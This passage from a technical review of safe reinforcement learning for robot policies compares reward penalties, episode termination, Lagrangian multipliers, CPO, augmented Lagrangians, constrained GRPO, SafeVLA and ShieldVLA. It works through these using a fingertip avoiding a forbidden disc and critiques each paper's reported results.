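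Distance is also a crude measure of danger, since a fingertip sliding past the disc at 2 cm may be safer than one heading straight for it from 5 cm. *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization* (Simsir, Demiray and Oguz, 2026) bases the penalty on predicted entry instead. The method, RADPO, trains a network to estimate a score for each state that reflects how likely a violation is and how soon it will come. A violation that is certain to occur in k steps scores a discount factor to the power k, and a rollout with no violation scores zero. With a factor of 0.9, certain entry in 5 steps scores 0.59, and in 20 steps 0.12. For each action, RADPO multiplies the score of the resulting state by a weight and subtracts the result from the reward.

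RADPO improves its diffusion policy by sampling several candidate actions, estimating the long-term penalized reward of each, and training the policy more heavily on the better ones. Simsir and colleagues compared this with a version that put a safety term, scaled by a multiplier, directly into the weights on the candidate actions. On two simulated navigation tasks, the multiplier version was unstable. Its returns dropped sharply, then recovered partially on one task and not at all on the other. The reward penalty gave higher returns and stayed closer to the cost limit. On a simulated running task, the multiplier version kept higher returns than the reward penalty while operating near the limit.

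This is evidence for penalties, particularly for diffusion policies, where the alternative disrupted learning on two of three tasks. It is weaker evidence for a fixed penalty, because RADPO raises the weight on its penalty when measured cost exceeds the limit and lowers it otherwise, much as training adjusts a multiplier. The experiments also set the cost limit at 25 per episode, which permits repeated violations, and trained policies online in simulation rather than fine-tuning existing ones.

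### Ending the episode on entry

The fingertip's reward is −1 per step, so if entering the disc ends the episode, running straight into it gives a return of −24, which is better than the −66 for avoiding it. A single penalty P on entry corrects this if P exceeds 42, since −24 − P is then below −66. If 30% of attempts enter the disc and the rest take 66 steps, standing still becomes the better choice once P exceeds about 155.

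A convenient intermediate penalty is 76, the number of steps left before the time limit. An attempt that ends in the disc then returns −100, the same as standing still until time runs out. A reward given only for success also scores these two outcomes equally, without an extra penalty.

Adding a constant to make every reward positive is riskier. If the fingertip earned +1 per step, reaching the goal in 66 steps would return 66, while waiting outside the disc until the 100-step limit would return 100, so the designer would also have to add a bonus of more than 34 for reaching the goal.

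*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) proposes learning the size of the penalty. Its formula depends on the range of rewards, the longest expected attempt and how much the robot's actions can affect whether it ends safely. For the fingertip, with attempts of up to 100 steps and full control over the outcome, the formula gives a penalty of 100, well above the 42 needed from the usual start. In practice, the algorithm sets the penalty to the gap between the highest and lowest values its value function has predicted.

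On a simulated navigation task in which any collision ended the episode, this method produced far fewer failures than two constrained RL methods with a cost limit of zero, though at a lower return. The task suited the method, which handles only violations that end the episode. In a small grid world, Nangue Tasse and colleagues also found that small penalties led to unsafe policies and large ones slowed learning.

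Termination can also be gradual. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) lets the robot continue after a violation but multiplies its current and future rewards by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the violation up to a maximum the designer chooses. The method assumes that rewards are never negative, because shrinking a future loss would make a violation attractive. If the fingertip were rewarded only for success and δ were 0.05 throughout the disc, 16 steps inside would leave it with 0.95¹⁶, or 44%, of that reward.

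Chane-Sane and colleagues tested this on a simulated four-legged robot with more than 60 constraints on its joints, contacts and gait. When every violation counted as a complete termination, the policy earned zero reward, which they attribute to poor exploration and the lack of a signal for recovering from a violation. The gradual version learned to walk and exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a constrained RL baseline that also earned less reward. At the policy's 50 steps per second, 0.5% is an average of one violating step every four seconds.

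Complete termination may work better for fine-tuning an arm to avoid a single disc-shaped region. The base policy already completes the task on some attempts, and one region interrupts far fewer of them than 60 constraints would. But if the base policy always crosses the region, every rollout ends there and the robot never receives the reward for going around it.

### A safety penalty in real-robot learning

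Hu, Stone and Martín-Martín (2025), in *SLAC*, used penalties to prepare a two-armed mobile robot for learning in the real world. They first trained a network in a rough simulator to turn high-level commands into sequences of motor actions. Its reward encouraged varied behaviour and included this safety term:

r_safe = −0.01‖a‖² − 0.1‖a − a_prev‖² − 0.2·[collision] − 0.05·[excessive force]

Here a is the current action, a_prev is the previous one, and each bracket is 1 if the event inside it occurs and 0 otherwise. With these weights, a collision lowers the reward by 0.2, as does an abrupt change of action whose squared size is 2. The robot then learned each task in the real world by choosing among the high-level commands, with a task reward that also penalized collisions and large contact forces.

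Across four wiping and sweeping tasks, the trained policies succeeded in 33 of 40 trials, with five safety violations during training. RLPD, a method that fine-tuned on the real robot using data from simulation, succeeded in 9 of 40 trials and had 130 violations. SERL, which learned from scratch, had no successes and 45 violations. Each method trained for 50 minutes per task on the real robot.

These results show that penalties can be part of an effective real-robot system, but not how much the penalties contributed. The high-level commands also changed how the robot explored, and Hu and colleagues did not test the system with only the safety term removed. Four of the five violations occurred on the task with an obstacle in front of the whiteboard. The simulator had no such obstacle, so the first stage of training could not have taught the robot to avoid it.

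## Limits on average cost, with an adjustable multiplier

A designer who uses a fixed penalty has to guess how large it needs to be. With a limit on cost, the designer decides how much time inside the region is acceptable, and training finds the penalty. The standard form of this problem is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) cites a 1999 book by Eitan Altman for the theory of CMDPs.

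A Markov decision process is the formal name for the usual RL setting of states, actions and rewards. The constrained version adds one or more costs, each with a limit d. If J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost per episode, the problem is to

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

When there are few states and the probability of moving from one to another is known, linear programming solves this exactly. A robot arm meets neither condition, so most methods work with the Lagrangian, which folds the limit into the objective through a multiplier λ ≥ 0:

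L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d)

The method evaluates each policy at the λ that makes L lowest, then chooses the policy with the highest resulting L. If a policy exceeds the limit, raising λ lowers L without bound, so the method cannot choose that policy. If a policy stays within the limit, L is lowest at λ = 0, where it equals the ordinary return.

Training alternates between two updates. With λ fixed, PPO or a similar algorithm improves the policy on the reward r − λc, which is the penalized reward of the previous section with λ as the penalty. Then, with the policy fixed, the algorithm measures the average cost and adjusts the multiplier with a step size α:

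λ ← max(0, λ + α·(J_C(π) − d))

Most papers discount the cost as well as the reward, which makes a limit looser than it looks. With γ = 0.99, the 16 steps the fingertip spends inside the disc add up to a cost of only 11.7, because they begin 24 steps into the episode. The example below does not discount.

### The disc with a limit of four steps

Suppose the limit is 4 steps inside the disc per episode, α is 0.01, and the policy adapts fully to each new multiplier. As with a fixed penalty, the fingertip crosses the disc when λ is below 0.125 and goes around when λ is above it. Crossing spends 16 steps inside the disc, 12 more than the limit, so λ rises by 0.12. Going around spends none, 4 fewer than the limit, so λ falls by 0.04.

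| Iteration | Multiplier | Route | Steps inside | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Through | 16 | 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.12 | Through | 16 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.24 | Around | 0 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.20 | Around | 0 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.16 | Around | 0 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.12 | Through | 16 | 0.24 |

From the third iteration on, the pattern repeats every four iterations. The policy crosses in one of the four, and the average cost is exactly 4.

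Yet none of these policies has a cost of 4. If training stops at iteration 6, the deployed robot will cross the disc every time. A smaller step size doesn't help much. With α = 0.001, the policy crosses in all of the first eleven iterations. The multiplier eventually stays between 0.124 and 0.136, but the policy still crosses in one iteration out of four.

Even a perfect solution would not keep the fingertip out of the forbidden region. A positive limit permits some entries, and when entering increases the return, the optimal policy enters as much as the limit allows. Here, the best policy within the limit crosses the region at random in a quarter of its attempts, for an average return of −65.5, compared with −66 for always going around.

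Real policies adapt more slowly than this one, which can make the swings larger. Suppose the share of attempts that cross can change by at most 10 percentage points per iteration. The multiplier passes the value needed, 0.125, in the second iteration, but it keeps rising because the cost is still above the limit. It peaks in the ninth iteration at 0.63, about five times the value needed. By the twelfth, the policy has stopped crossing, and it doesn't cross for another eleven iterations while the multiplier slowly falls. Crossings then return and reach half of all attempts before the multiplier has risen enough to reduce them.

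### A limit of zero

For a region that the robot must never enter, the natural choice is d = 0. In the idealized example, the first crossing raises the multiplier λ to 0.16. The fingertip goes around the region from then on, and λ never changes again.

With a limit of zero, the multiplier λ can never fall, because cost cannot be negative. Every accidental entry during exploration therefore raises it permanently. The unskilled policy from the previous section, which averaged 4.8 steps inside, would add 0.048 to λ per iteration. If the policy did not improve, λ would pass 7.1, the point at which standing still scores better, after about 150 iterations. If it learned to go around after 100 iterations, λ would stay at 4.8, nearly forty times the necessary value.

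The theory also becomes weaker when the limit is zero. *Ranking-Augmented On-Policy Optimization with Adaptive Advantage-Normalization for Constrained Control* (2026) gives the usual guarantee that the alternating updates converge under a Slater-type condition. In its ordinary form, this condition requires some policy to have an average cost strictly below the limit, which is impossible at a zero limit because costs cannot be negative. A finite multiplier may still be enough, as it is for the disc, and the result of Massiani and colleagues on penalties covers many cases with deterministic motion. But if random disturbances give every policy some chance of entering the forbidden region, no policy meets the limit and the multiplier grows throughout training.

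A small positive limit avoids this but makes the signal noisier. Suppose the limit is 0.01 steps per episode and a typical accidental entry lasts four steps. The limit then allows one entry in 400 episodes. With batches of 50 episodes, about seven batches in eight would contain no entry and lower the multiplier slightly. A batch with one entry would have an average cost eight times the limit.

### Constrained Policy Optimization

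Achiam and colleagues designed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) to keep every policy within the limits during training, not only the final one. At each iteration, CPO uses the latest rollouts to predict how a change in the policy would affect return and cost, then picks the change with the highest predicted return among those that keep predicted cost within the limit. Because these predictions hold only near the current policy, CPO also caps the average change in the policy's action probabilities at a small number δ. It does not carry a multiplier from one iteration to the next.

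Their paper proves a bound on how far the new policy can exceed the limit:

J_C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε / (1 − γ)²

ε is the largest amount, over all states, by which the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 times ε. If ε were a single step inside the region, the bound would allow the policy to exceed the limit by 1,400 steps, even though an episode lasts at most 100. Achiam and colleagues also derived an update that guarantees the policy stays within the limits, but its steps are too small to be practical. It is also certain to have a solution only if the first policy already meets the limits, and a base policy does not meet them if its demonstrators worked straight through the region.

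CPO trained neural networks for simulated walking robots under such limits, which was new in 2017. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), simpler Lagrangian methods have since kept to their cost limits more consistently than CPO in Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks.

### A squared term and a damped multiplier

Later work has mostly kept the multiplier and tried to steady it. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *PPO-EAL*, add a term that grows with the square of the excess cost:

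L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ·(J_C(π) − d) − (β/2)·max(0, J_C(π) − d)²

This is called an augmented Lagrangian. On the disc, it makes the choice of route change gradually with λ instead of switching suddenly. With β = 0.1, the best policy for any λ below 0.125 has an average cost of 4 + 10·(0.125 − λ). At λ = 0 it crosses in 33% of attempts instead of all of them, for a cost of 5.25. The excess over 4 raises λ by 0.0125, and each later iteration closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 0.125, so the cost approaches 4 without overshooting. The squared term alone would need an infinite β to remove the excess completely. A finite β is enough when combined with a suitable multiplier, which is what Ding and colleagues mean by calling their method exact.

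They also damp the multiplier by adding k·(J_C − previous J_C) to its update, where k is a constant. When cost is falling, this term is negative and keeps the multiplier lower. In the example of the slow-moving policy, with k = 0.05 and no squared term, the multiplier peaks at 0.27 instead of 0.63. The share of attempts that cross then settles between 20% and 30%, close to the 25% that the limit allows.

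The simulation results are less clear than the arithmetic. In one test, a seven-joint Franka arm reached for random poses, and its joints and gripper were each allowed to exceed 90% of their permitted speeds at most 0.1% of the time. Damped PPO-EAL met both limits and earned a reward of 33.7, against 18.7 for PPO with an ordinary multiplier. But P3O, an earlier method that penalizes any excess over the limit, earned 33.3 and exceeded those speeds roughly a twentieth as often. Ding and colleagues call P3O overly conservative, but many users with a forbidden region to protect would give up 1% of the reward for so many fewer violations.

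On a simulated four-legged robot, damped PPO-EAL met all three limits in the main comparison. When Ding and colleagues repeated the training with five random seeds, two runs met every limit, one slightly exceeded a limit and two failed. Both versions of the method failed to meet the limits when the permitted rate of excessive torque was one in 100,000.

The hardware results are more encouraging. The robot had to fit a gear onto a shaft, using a policy trained in simulation to exceed 15 newtons of contact force at most 0.2% of the time. Over 20 real trials, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% and plain PPO in 30%. In successful trials, the average peak force was 53 newtons for plain PPO, 29 for PPO-EAL and 22 with damping. Even the gentlest policy therefore typically exceeded 15 newtons at some point in a successful trial, which the constraint permits because it only limits how often violations occur.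 Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are soft and plan to add a shield.

### Multipliers in diffusion policies

According to *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (Cheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), an unsteady multiplier λ does more harm to a diffusion policy. Each denoising step in the paper's policy moves toward actions with a low value of −Q + λ·(Q_c − h), where Q is the predicted return after an action, Q_c is the predicted cost and h is the limit. Two learned networks estimate Q and Q_c, and both are inaccurate early in training, so the gradients that guide the denoising are erratic. Each jump in λ then changes them all at once.

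Their method, ALGD, also adds a squared term to the Lagrangian. This term makes the slope steeper as the predicted cost rises past the limit, so denoising moves more reliably toward permitted actions. ALGD also averages the predictions of several cost networks. In a direct comparison, the multiplier swung widely with the standard Lagrangian, but with the augmented one it settled at zero and the policy met its limit much sooner. This approach may remedy the instability that Simsir and colleagues saw when they put a multiplier directly into the training of a diffusion policy.

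Cheng and colleagues also tried the squared term with an ordinary policy that draws its actions from a bell curve, but it brought no consistent improvement. On simulated navigation and running tasks, ALGD met every cost limit with competitive returns. They trained it only in simulation, without starting from a base policy, and they have no proof that the combined updates converge. They argue that the squared term leaves the optimal policy unchanged, but by their own formulas it changes the score of any action near the limit whose predicted cost is not exactly h. For a policy that keeps some randomness, their claim can therefore hold only approximately.

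### Why GRPO needs separate normalization

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can keep a multiplier from changing the update gradually. In the earlier example, two fingertip rollouts cross the disc and two go around. With λ = 0.01, the penalized returns are −64.16 for the crossings and −66 for the others, so after normalization the crossings get an advantage of +1. With λ = 0.12, the returns are −65.92 and −66, and the crossings still get +1. At λ = 0.13 they get −1. Raising the multiplier has no effect on this group's update until it passes 0.125, when the advantages change sign but keep the same size.

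Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, analyze the general case. When a task has several costs, the spread of the combined signal depends on all the multipliers, so raising one also changes the effective weight of the others. They therefore normalize the reward and each cost separately before combining them. If the cost has weight w and the reward has weight 1 − w, the crossings in the example get an advantage of 1 − 2w, which falls steadily as w rises. As a side effect, the advantage now changes sign at w = 0.5 however many extra steps the detour takes. Girgis and colleagues accept that the new update no longer follows the original Lagrangian exactly.

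Girgis and colleagues first tested both versions in a small grid world where a fifth of the tiles were lava and violations were limited to 1%. Separate normalization gave steadier learning across five seeds, and violations rose toward the permitted 1%. The combined version drove violations almost to zero early on and kept them there, even though its multipliers stayed small. They reasonably consider this a flaw, because the multipliers no longer controlled the outcome, but someone with a real forbidden region might still prefer having almost no violations.

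Their larger test fine-tuned a vision-language model that had already learned to plan driving routes by imitation. There were three constraints, and each had to be satisfied in 99% of scenes. Before fine-tuning, the planned route stayed on the drivable area in 78.9% of ordinary scenes. Constrained GRPO raised this to 88.7% with combined normalization and 92.8% with separate normalization, while PPO with a multiplier reached 89.1%. PPO avoided at-fault collisions in 98.6% of scenes, compared with about 96% for both versions of Constrained GRPO, but made less progress along the route. Separate normalization clearly helped here, but no method reached 99% for the drivable area, which is the constraint most like a forbidden region.

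### SafeVLA

The best-known use of a multiplier for fine-tuning a robot policy is SafeVLA, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, presented at the NeurIPS conference. Its robot moves through simulated homes and handles objects with an arm. The base policy, SPOC, is a VLA that learned by imitation and chooses among discrete actions. Zhang and colleagues define five hazards:

- **Corners:** the robot gets stuck or collides repeatedly in a confined space.
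- **Blind spots:** it hits an obstacle that it saw earlier but can no longer see.
- **Fragile collections:** it damages delicate items near the one it is handling.
- **Critical points:** it makes a precariously placed object fall, such as a knife on the edge of a table.
- **Dangerous equipment:** it touches something it must avoid entirely, such as a lit stove.

A program checks for each hazard. For corners, it counts the reachable and unreachable points on the map around the robot and records a violation if the robot collides where few points are reachable. Violations involving corners or dangerous equipment add a cost of 1 at each step where they occur. The other three hazards each depend on a sequence of events, so they add a cost of 1 at the last step of the sequence.

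A policy can only learn to avoid hazards it encounters. Zhang and colleagues therefore drew on 150,000 generated homes and a library of 800,000 objects, and made sure that the five hazards occurred often. The resulting benchmark, Safety-CHORES, has three tasks: finding an object, picking one up from a surface in front of the robot, and fetching, which combines the two. Training instead in simple one-room scenes without the hazards raised the average cost of finding an object from 1.85 to 5.01 and lowered the success rate from 86.5% to 64.5%.

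Training uses PPO with an ordinary multiplier. Each update combines the two advantages as (A_reward − λ·A_cost)/(1 + λ), where the division keeps a large multiplier from producing an oversized update. A single multiplier covers the sum of all five costs and starts at 0.001, so cost has little effect at first. The limit is 20% of the cost reached by FLaRe, an earlier method that fine-tunes the same kind of policy on task reward alone. For finding an object, the limit is about 2.3 violations per episode. The table gives the success rate and the average cost per episode.

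| Task | Base policy | Task reward only (FLaRe) | FLaRe with a fixed penalty | SafeVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 43.0%, 13.5 | 82.2%, 12.4 | 75.0%, 4.8 | 86.5%, 1.9 |
| Pick up | 86.0%, 10.3 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 92.8%, 0.4 |
| Fetch | 14.0%, 14.0 | 60.5%, 43.4 | 45.0%, 18.2 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

Zhang and colleagues report in their abstract that SafeVLA reduced cost by 83.58% and raised success by 3.85%. Both figures compare SafeVLA with FLaRe, averaged over the three tasks. Mean cost fell from 20.9 to 3.4 violations per episode, and more than half of that fall came from fetching. The success figure is a relative change, since mean success rose from about 78% to 81%, or three percentage points. SafeVLA's mean cost was also 73% lower than the base policy's and 66% lower than with the fixed penalty.

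The fetching row also shows what fine-tuning on task reward alone can do. FLaRe raised success from 14% to 60.5% and tripled the violations.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the multiplier with several fixed penalties. None of the penalties that kept cost within the limit matched the multiplier's success rate, which is good evidence for adjusting the weight during training. Oscillation does not seem to have been a serious problem. On the task of finding an object, cost fell below the limit within about the first million of 15 million training steps and stayed there. Two methods that update the multiplier in more elaborate ways, one of them an augmented Lagrangian, brought no consistent gain. On the pick-up task, their costs were 1.65 and 2.27, compared with 0.37 for the ordinary multiplier.

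### What an average can hide

SafeVLA's robot still commits about two violations per episode when finding an object and eight when fetching one, and its limits allow this. *Physical AI* makes the general objection that a limit on expected cost does not guarantee safety in any single episode. The objection also applies to *SafeDojo* (2026), which uses the same formulation to train a VLA on imagined attempts. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) adds that such training can leave occasional but critical violations. *VLSA* (2025) points out that nothing in a policy like SafeVLA's explicitly enforces a boundary after training.

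Adding the five costs together can also hide an increase in one of them. SafeVLA had 0.535 corner violations per episode, compared with 7.79 for FLaRe, and it also improved on FLaRe for three other hazards. However, it had more violations involving dangerous equipment, the hazard most like a forbidden region, at 0.065 per episode compared with 0.020. Counts this small may be noise, but the method cannot prevent such a trade because it limits only the total cost. Giving dangerous equipment its own limit and multiplier would fix that part of the problem.

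Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection about averages and also examined the worst episodes. They report that SafeVLA eliminated episodes with a cost above 10, and that the cost of its worst episode was a thirty-fifth of FLaRe's worst. The first result is very unlikely to include fetching, where the average cost is already 8.1. They also built scenes with unfamiliar goals and instructions, in which almost every attempt fails. SafeVLA's average cost in these scenes was 2.20, compared with 14.63 for the base policy and 71.68 for FLaRe. Its robot tended to explore cautiously for a while and then stop, whereas the others kept colliding with things. This way of failing is valuable, and a limit on average cost did not require it. But 2.20 is also an average, so it does not show how bad the worst of those episodes were.

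The SafeVLA paper also argues that the policy's safety is largely independent of whether it succeeds. The correlation between cost and success was −0.39 for FLaRe and −0.18 for SafeVLA. The paper treats the second as no correlation because its p-value, 0.0136, is above the 1% significance level, but it would be significant at the more common 5% level. Failed episodes probably still have higher costs with SafeVLA, though the link is weaker than with FLaRe.

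In a test on new kinds of violation, such as hitting walls or getting stuck in doorways, SafeVLA had a total cost of 0.53 and FLaRe had 11.14. The original five definitions already covered at least 95% of these events, so the test provides little evidence about hazards of a different kind.

The limit also applies only to the training conditions. When Zhang and colleagues changed colours, lighting and materials in the simulated homes, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.85 to 2.94, above the limit of 2.3. Changing the colours alone raised the cost of fetching to 15.3. They also showed that the trained policy could pick up objects while avoiding obstacles on a real two-armed robot, but they gave no violation counts. On that robot, the policy received object positions that separate software had extracted from the camera images, rather than the raw images.

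## Switching between task reward and recovery with a learned safety estimate

A multiplier sets a single exchange rate between task reward and cost, so preventing a shortcut that saves more time takes a larger multiplier. Another approach trains the policy only to get away from the region in states where a violation threatens, and only to improve at the task in all other states. Because this approach never adds reward and cost together, in principle no amount of time saved can make up for a step inside the region.

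Early versions switched the objective for the whole update. After each batch of rollouts, *CRPO* (2020) compares the average cost with its limit. If the average is above the limit, the next update only reduces cost, and if it is below, the update only raises reward. The unskilled fingertip policy averages 4.8 steps inside the disc, so with a limit of 4 steps, *CRPO* would use a whole update to reduce cost, although 70% of the policy's attempts never touched the disc. A policy that crosses the disc once in 100 attempts averages only 0.16 steps inside it and would never trigger a cost-reducing update.

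*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) makes the switch sensitive to rare failures. It compares the distribution of episode costs, including the share of episodes that reach the limit, with a reference the designer chooses. If the two differ too much, it stops optimizing reward and only reduces cost. It still makes one decision for all states at once.

ShieldVLA, by Tayal and Nambi, switches between task reward and recovery state by state. Everything described below happens only in training. The deployed robot runs the VLA alone, without a shield, despite the method's name.

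### Turning camera frames into margins

The method needs a safety margin for every frame, but it assumes that nobody can measure one directly. Instead, a general-purpose vision-language model, Qwen3-VL-8B, rates each frame on several questions, or rubrics, with a score between 0 and 1. For a small wheeled robot there are five:

| Rubric | Question | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
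| Heading | Is the robot moving toward it? | 4 |
| Contact | Is the robot touching it? | 5 |
| Occlusion | How much of it is hidden? | 2 |
| Clearance | How much room is left to manoeuvre? | 3 |

The prompt describes several points on each scale. For proximity, 0.6 means the obstacle fills a noticeable part of the frame, and 1.0 means the robot is about to touch it. The weighted scores add up to a danger score ρ between 0 and 19.

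The danger score ρ has no natural zero, so the next stage calibrates it against one label per episode recording whether anything unsafe happened. The method copies the label to every frame of the episode and fits a logistic regression, which estimates the probability that a frame comes from an unsafe episode as 1/(1 + e^−(aρ + b)). The margin is −(aρ + b). If the fit gives a = 0.5 and b = −4, a danger score of 6 becomes a margin of +1 and a score of 12 becomes −2.

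These labels are crude because when the fingertip crosses the disc, all 64 frames get the unsafe label, even though the fingertip is inside for only 16. The resulting margin is also not a distance, so it isn't comparable to the fingertip's 6.25 cm stopping distance.

Tayal and Nambi used 160 frames from the wheeled robot's task to measure how well the scores separate safe frames from unsafe ones shortly before contact. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random unsafe frame scores as more dangerous than a random safe one, so guessing gives 0.5. The five rubrics reached 0.512. A larger model then examined pairs of frames that the rubrics had ranked wrongly and proposed two more questions, about the obstacle's edge and its overlap with the robot. Adding these raised the AUROC to 0.608. On SafeVLA's task of finding an object, the AUROC over all frames was 0.548. The published prompt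 for that robot includes a statement that the simulator has detected a violation, which is false for most frames and unlikely to help.

### The critic and the gate

A separate network, the safety critic, takes a frame and an action and estimates the worst future margin. It is trained alongside the policy with the discounted reachability backup, on up to 500,000 stored steps.

For robots with continuous actions, the backup uses the policy's own next action rather than the safest one available, so the critic estimates whether the current policy will stay out of the region, not whether any policy could. This matters if someone declares a region forbidden after the demonstrations. If the fingertip's base policy always drives straight through the disc, applying the backup along that route with γ = 0.99 gives the starting position a value of −4 cm, although it is 30 cm from the rim. The critic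 would rate the entire approach as unsafe. With γ = 0.95, the starting value is +11 cm and the value turns negative only 12 steps before the rim. Tayal and Nambi used 0.99 for their robot arm and 0.95 for the wheeled robot.

The gate then chooses between two updates. For each recorded observation o, it takes the policy's mean action ā and compares the critic's estimate Q(o, ā) with a small threshold δ:

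- If Q(o, ā) > δ, the policy gets the ordinary PPO update on task reward.
- If Q(o, ā) ≤ δ, the policy gets no task update. Training instead minimizes −β·Q(o, ā), which shifts the mean action in whatever direction the critic rates as safer.

The weight β is a multiplier that rises when the average cost exceeds a budget. Unlike SafeVLA's multiplier, it has no effect on states that pass the gate. It stays between 0.5 and 15, so states that fail the gate always get some safety update.

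The gate reduces the conflict between speed and safety but does not remove it. In a state that passes the gate, PPO's advantage still includes all the task reward that follows, even reward that the robot earns by crossing the forbidden region. Updates at the start of the route can therefore favour the straight line while updates near the disc push the fingertip away from the disc, and both change the same network weights. *FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to all methods that put safety into the policy's own objective, including those that distinguish feasible from infeasible states. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026), which uses the same split between feasible and infeasible states, also warns that training a policy jointly with its reward and safety estimates can be unstable.

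### An arm reaching past a cylinder

The test closest to this report's subject is Franka-Reach. A simulated seven-joint arm has to move its end-effector to a target on a table, past an upright cylinder 8 cm in radius and 55 cm tall. The cylinder's position changes between episodes, and touching it ends the episode. The base policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA that had learned from demonstrations in the same scene. Tayal and Nambi ran 200 test episodes per method:

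| Method | Safe success rate | Average cost per episode |
|---|---|---|
| No safety mechanism | 0.10 | 45.0 |
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 13.4 |
| VisionCBF | 0.29 | 6.8 |
| ShieldVLA | 0.45 | 3.5 |

VisionCBF learns a control barrier function from images. ShieldVLA clearly did best, and its results varied little over three training runs, with standard deviations of 0.03 in success and 0.74 in cost. It still failed in more than half the episodes and exceeded its cost budget of 2.0. On the wheeled robot's task, it exceeded its budget by more, with a cost of 6.9 against a budget of 3.0.

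The cost figures are hard to interpret. Contact ends the episode, so a cost of 45 cannot be a count of steps in contact, and the paper does not explain what else it includes. The reward can also favour an early collision over a slow failure, as with the fingertip that ends its episode by running into the disc. The reward at each step is minus the arm's distance to the target in metres, so an arm that hovers half a metre away for all 400 steps gets a return of −200, while one that hits the cylinder after 50 steps at that distance gets −25. This makes the test harder for any method with a weak safety signal.

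Across the five simulated tasks, ShieldVLA's success rate was on average 0.13 higher than SafeVLA's. The abstract also reports a 57% lower cost, but this average is correct only if ShieldVLA's cost was zero on Dubins-VL, where a simulated car that cannot brake has to steer around circular obstacles. The paper's text gives zero for that task, but its results table gives 1.3, which matches the average of three training runs. With 1.3, the average reduction is 47%.

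Tayal and Nambi's definition of success isn't quite consistent either. They count an episode as successful only if the robot reaches the goal without a violation, but their appendix defines success on Dubins-VL as just reaching the goal. The two definitions agree on Franka-Reach, because an arm that touches the cylinder never finishes the task. On the two household tasks from SafeVLA's benchmark, the policy with no safety mechanism scored 0.45 and 0.15, close to the 0.43 and 0.14 that SafeVLA's base policy scored before fine-tuning. Those results are probably from the base policy rather than from a policy fine-tuned on task reward alone.

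### How much the gate and the labels contribute

To isolate the gate's effect, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic and rubrics but used the critic's estimate as a penalty with a multiplier instead. They ran this comparison on TurtleBot-Nav, where a wheeled robot drives to a ball of a given colour with an obstacle in the way.

| Method on TurtleBot-Nav | Safe success rate | Average cost per episode |
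|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 0.34 | 14.6 |
| Safety critic as a penalty | 0.33 | 7.8 |
| Safety critic as a gate | 0.54 | 6.9 |

The penalty version had about half of SafeVLA's cost and almost the same success rate. Adding the gate raised success considerably but lowered cost by only 12%. On this task, the critic seems to account for most of the reduction in violations and the gate for most of the gain in success.

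The two versions also differ less than their description suggests. The penalty is λ·max(0, −Q), which is zero wherever the critic rates the action as safe, so both versions push the policy toward safety only where there is a risk of a violation. The main difference is that the gate also switches off the task reward there. Switching it off helped the robot complete its task, but the evidence comes from only one task.

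Another ablation replaced the rubric scores with a binary label, +1 when the robot was safe and −5 on collision. On Franka-Reach, safe success fell from 0.45 to 0.25, but cost also fell, from 3.50 to 1.20. Both also fell on TurtleBot-Nav. On the household fetching task, binary labels instead raised both success (from 0.49 to 0.60) and cost (from 5.50 to 7.14).

Tayal and Nambi attribute the lower success to binary labels, which they say carry no information away from the boundary and so make the gate close too early. The arithmetic supports the claim that the gate closes too early. If the policy's route leads to a collision in k steps, the backup gives a value of 1 − 6γ^k. With γ = 0.99, this is negative from 178 steps before contact, or 3.6 seconds at the arm's 50 steps per second. If the collision label were −1 instead of −5, the value would be negative for only the last 69 steps. Part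 of the difference between the two kinds of label may therefore come from the choice of −5. If the arm must never touch the cylinder, the binary version may be better, since it had a third of the cost and stayed within the budget.

Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025) give another reason to prefer graded margins in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*. A classifier's output jumps at the boundary and is almost flat elsewhere. A safety value built on it has the same shape, so very different actions get nearly the same score. A flat critic would give ShieldVLA's safety update little direction. They penalize steep slopes while training the classifier, which produces a graded margin from binary labels without rubrics.

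More accurate rubric scores made little difference to the policy. Tayal and Nambi repeated the wheeled robot's training with scores from a smaller model, whose AUROC was 0.55 at best and which at first gave every rubric the same score on a given frame. The resulting policy had a success rate of 0.56 and a cost of 7.59, compared with 0.54 and 6.90 for the policy trained with the larger model's scores.

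The threshold δ had a clearer effect. On Dubins-VL, raising it from 0 to 0.05 cut the cost from 4.24 to 0.82, while success rose from 0.42 to 0.46. At 0.15, the cost was 0.08 and success was 0.41. This suggests that a small buffer barely reduces success. However, the main results used a threshold of 0.2 and had a cost of 1.3, which does not fit the trend of cost falling as δ rises.

### What a learned estimate cannot guarantee

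The reachability guarantee holds for the exact safety value, which the critic only approximates. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the convergence proof for the backup does not carry over to a neural network trained on limited data, and they describe all their safety claims as empirical. The rubrics add another source of error because the critic learns which frames the vision-language model rates as dangerous, and those ratings can be wrong. Rating errors were not the main problem on Dubins-VL, though, since a version of the method trained on exact distances still had a cost of 1.13, only slightly below the 1.3 with rubrics.

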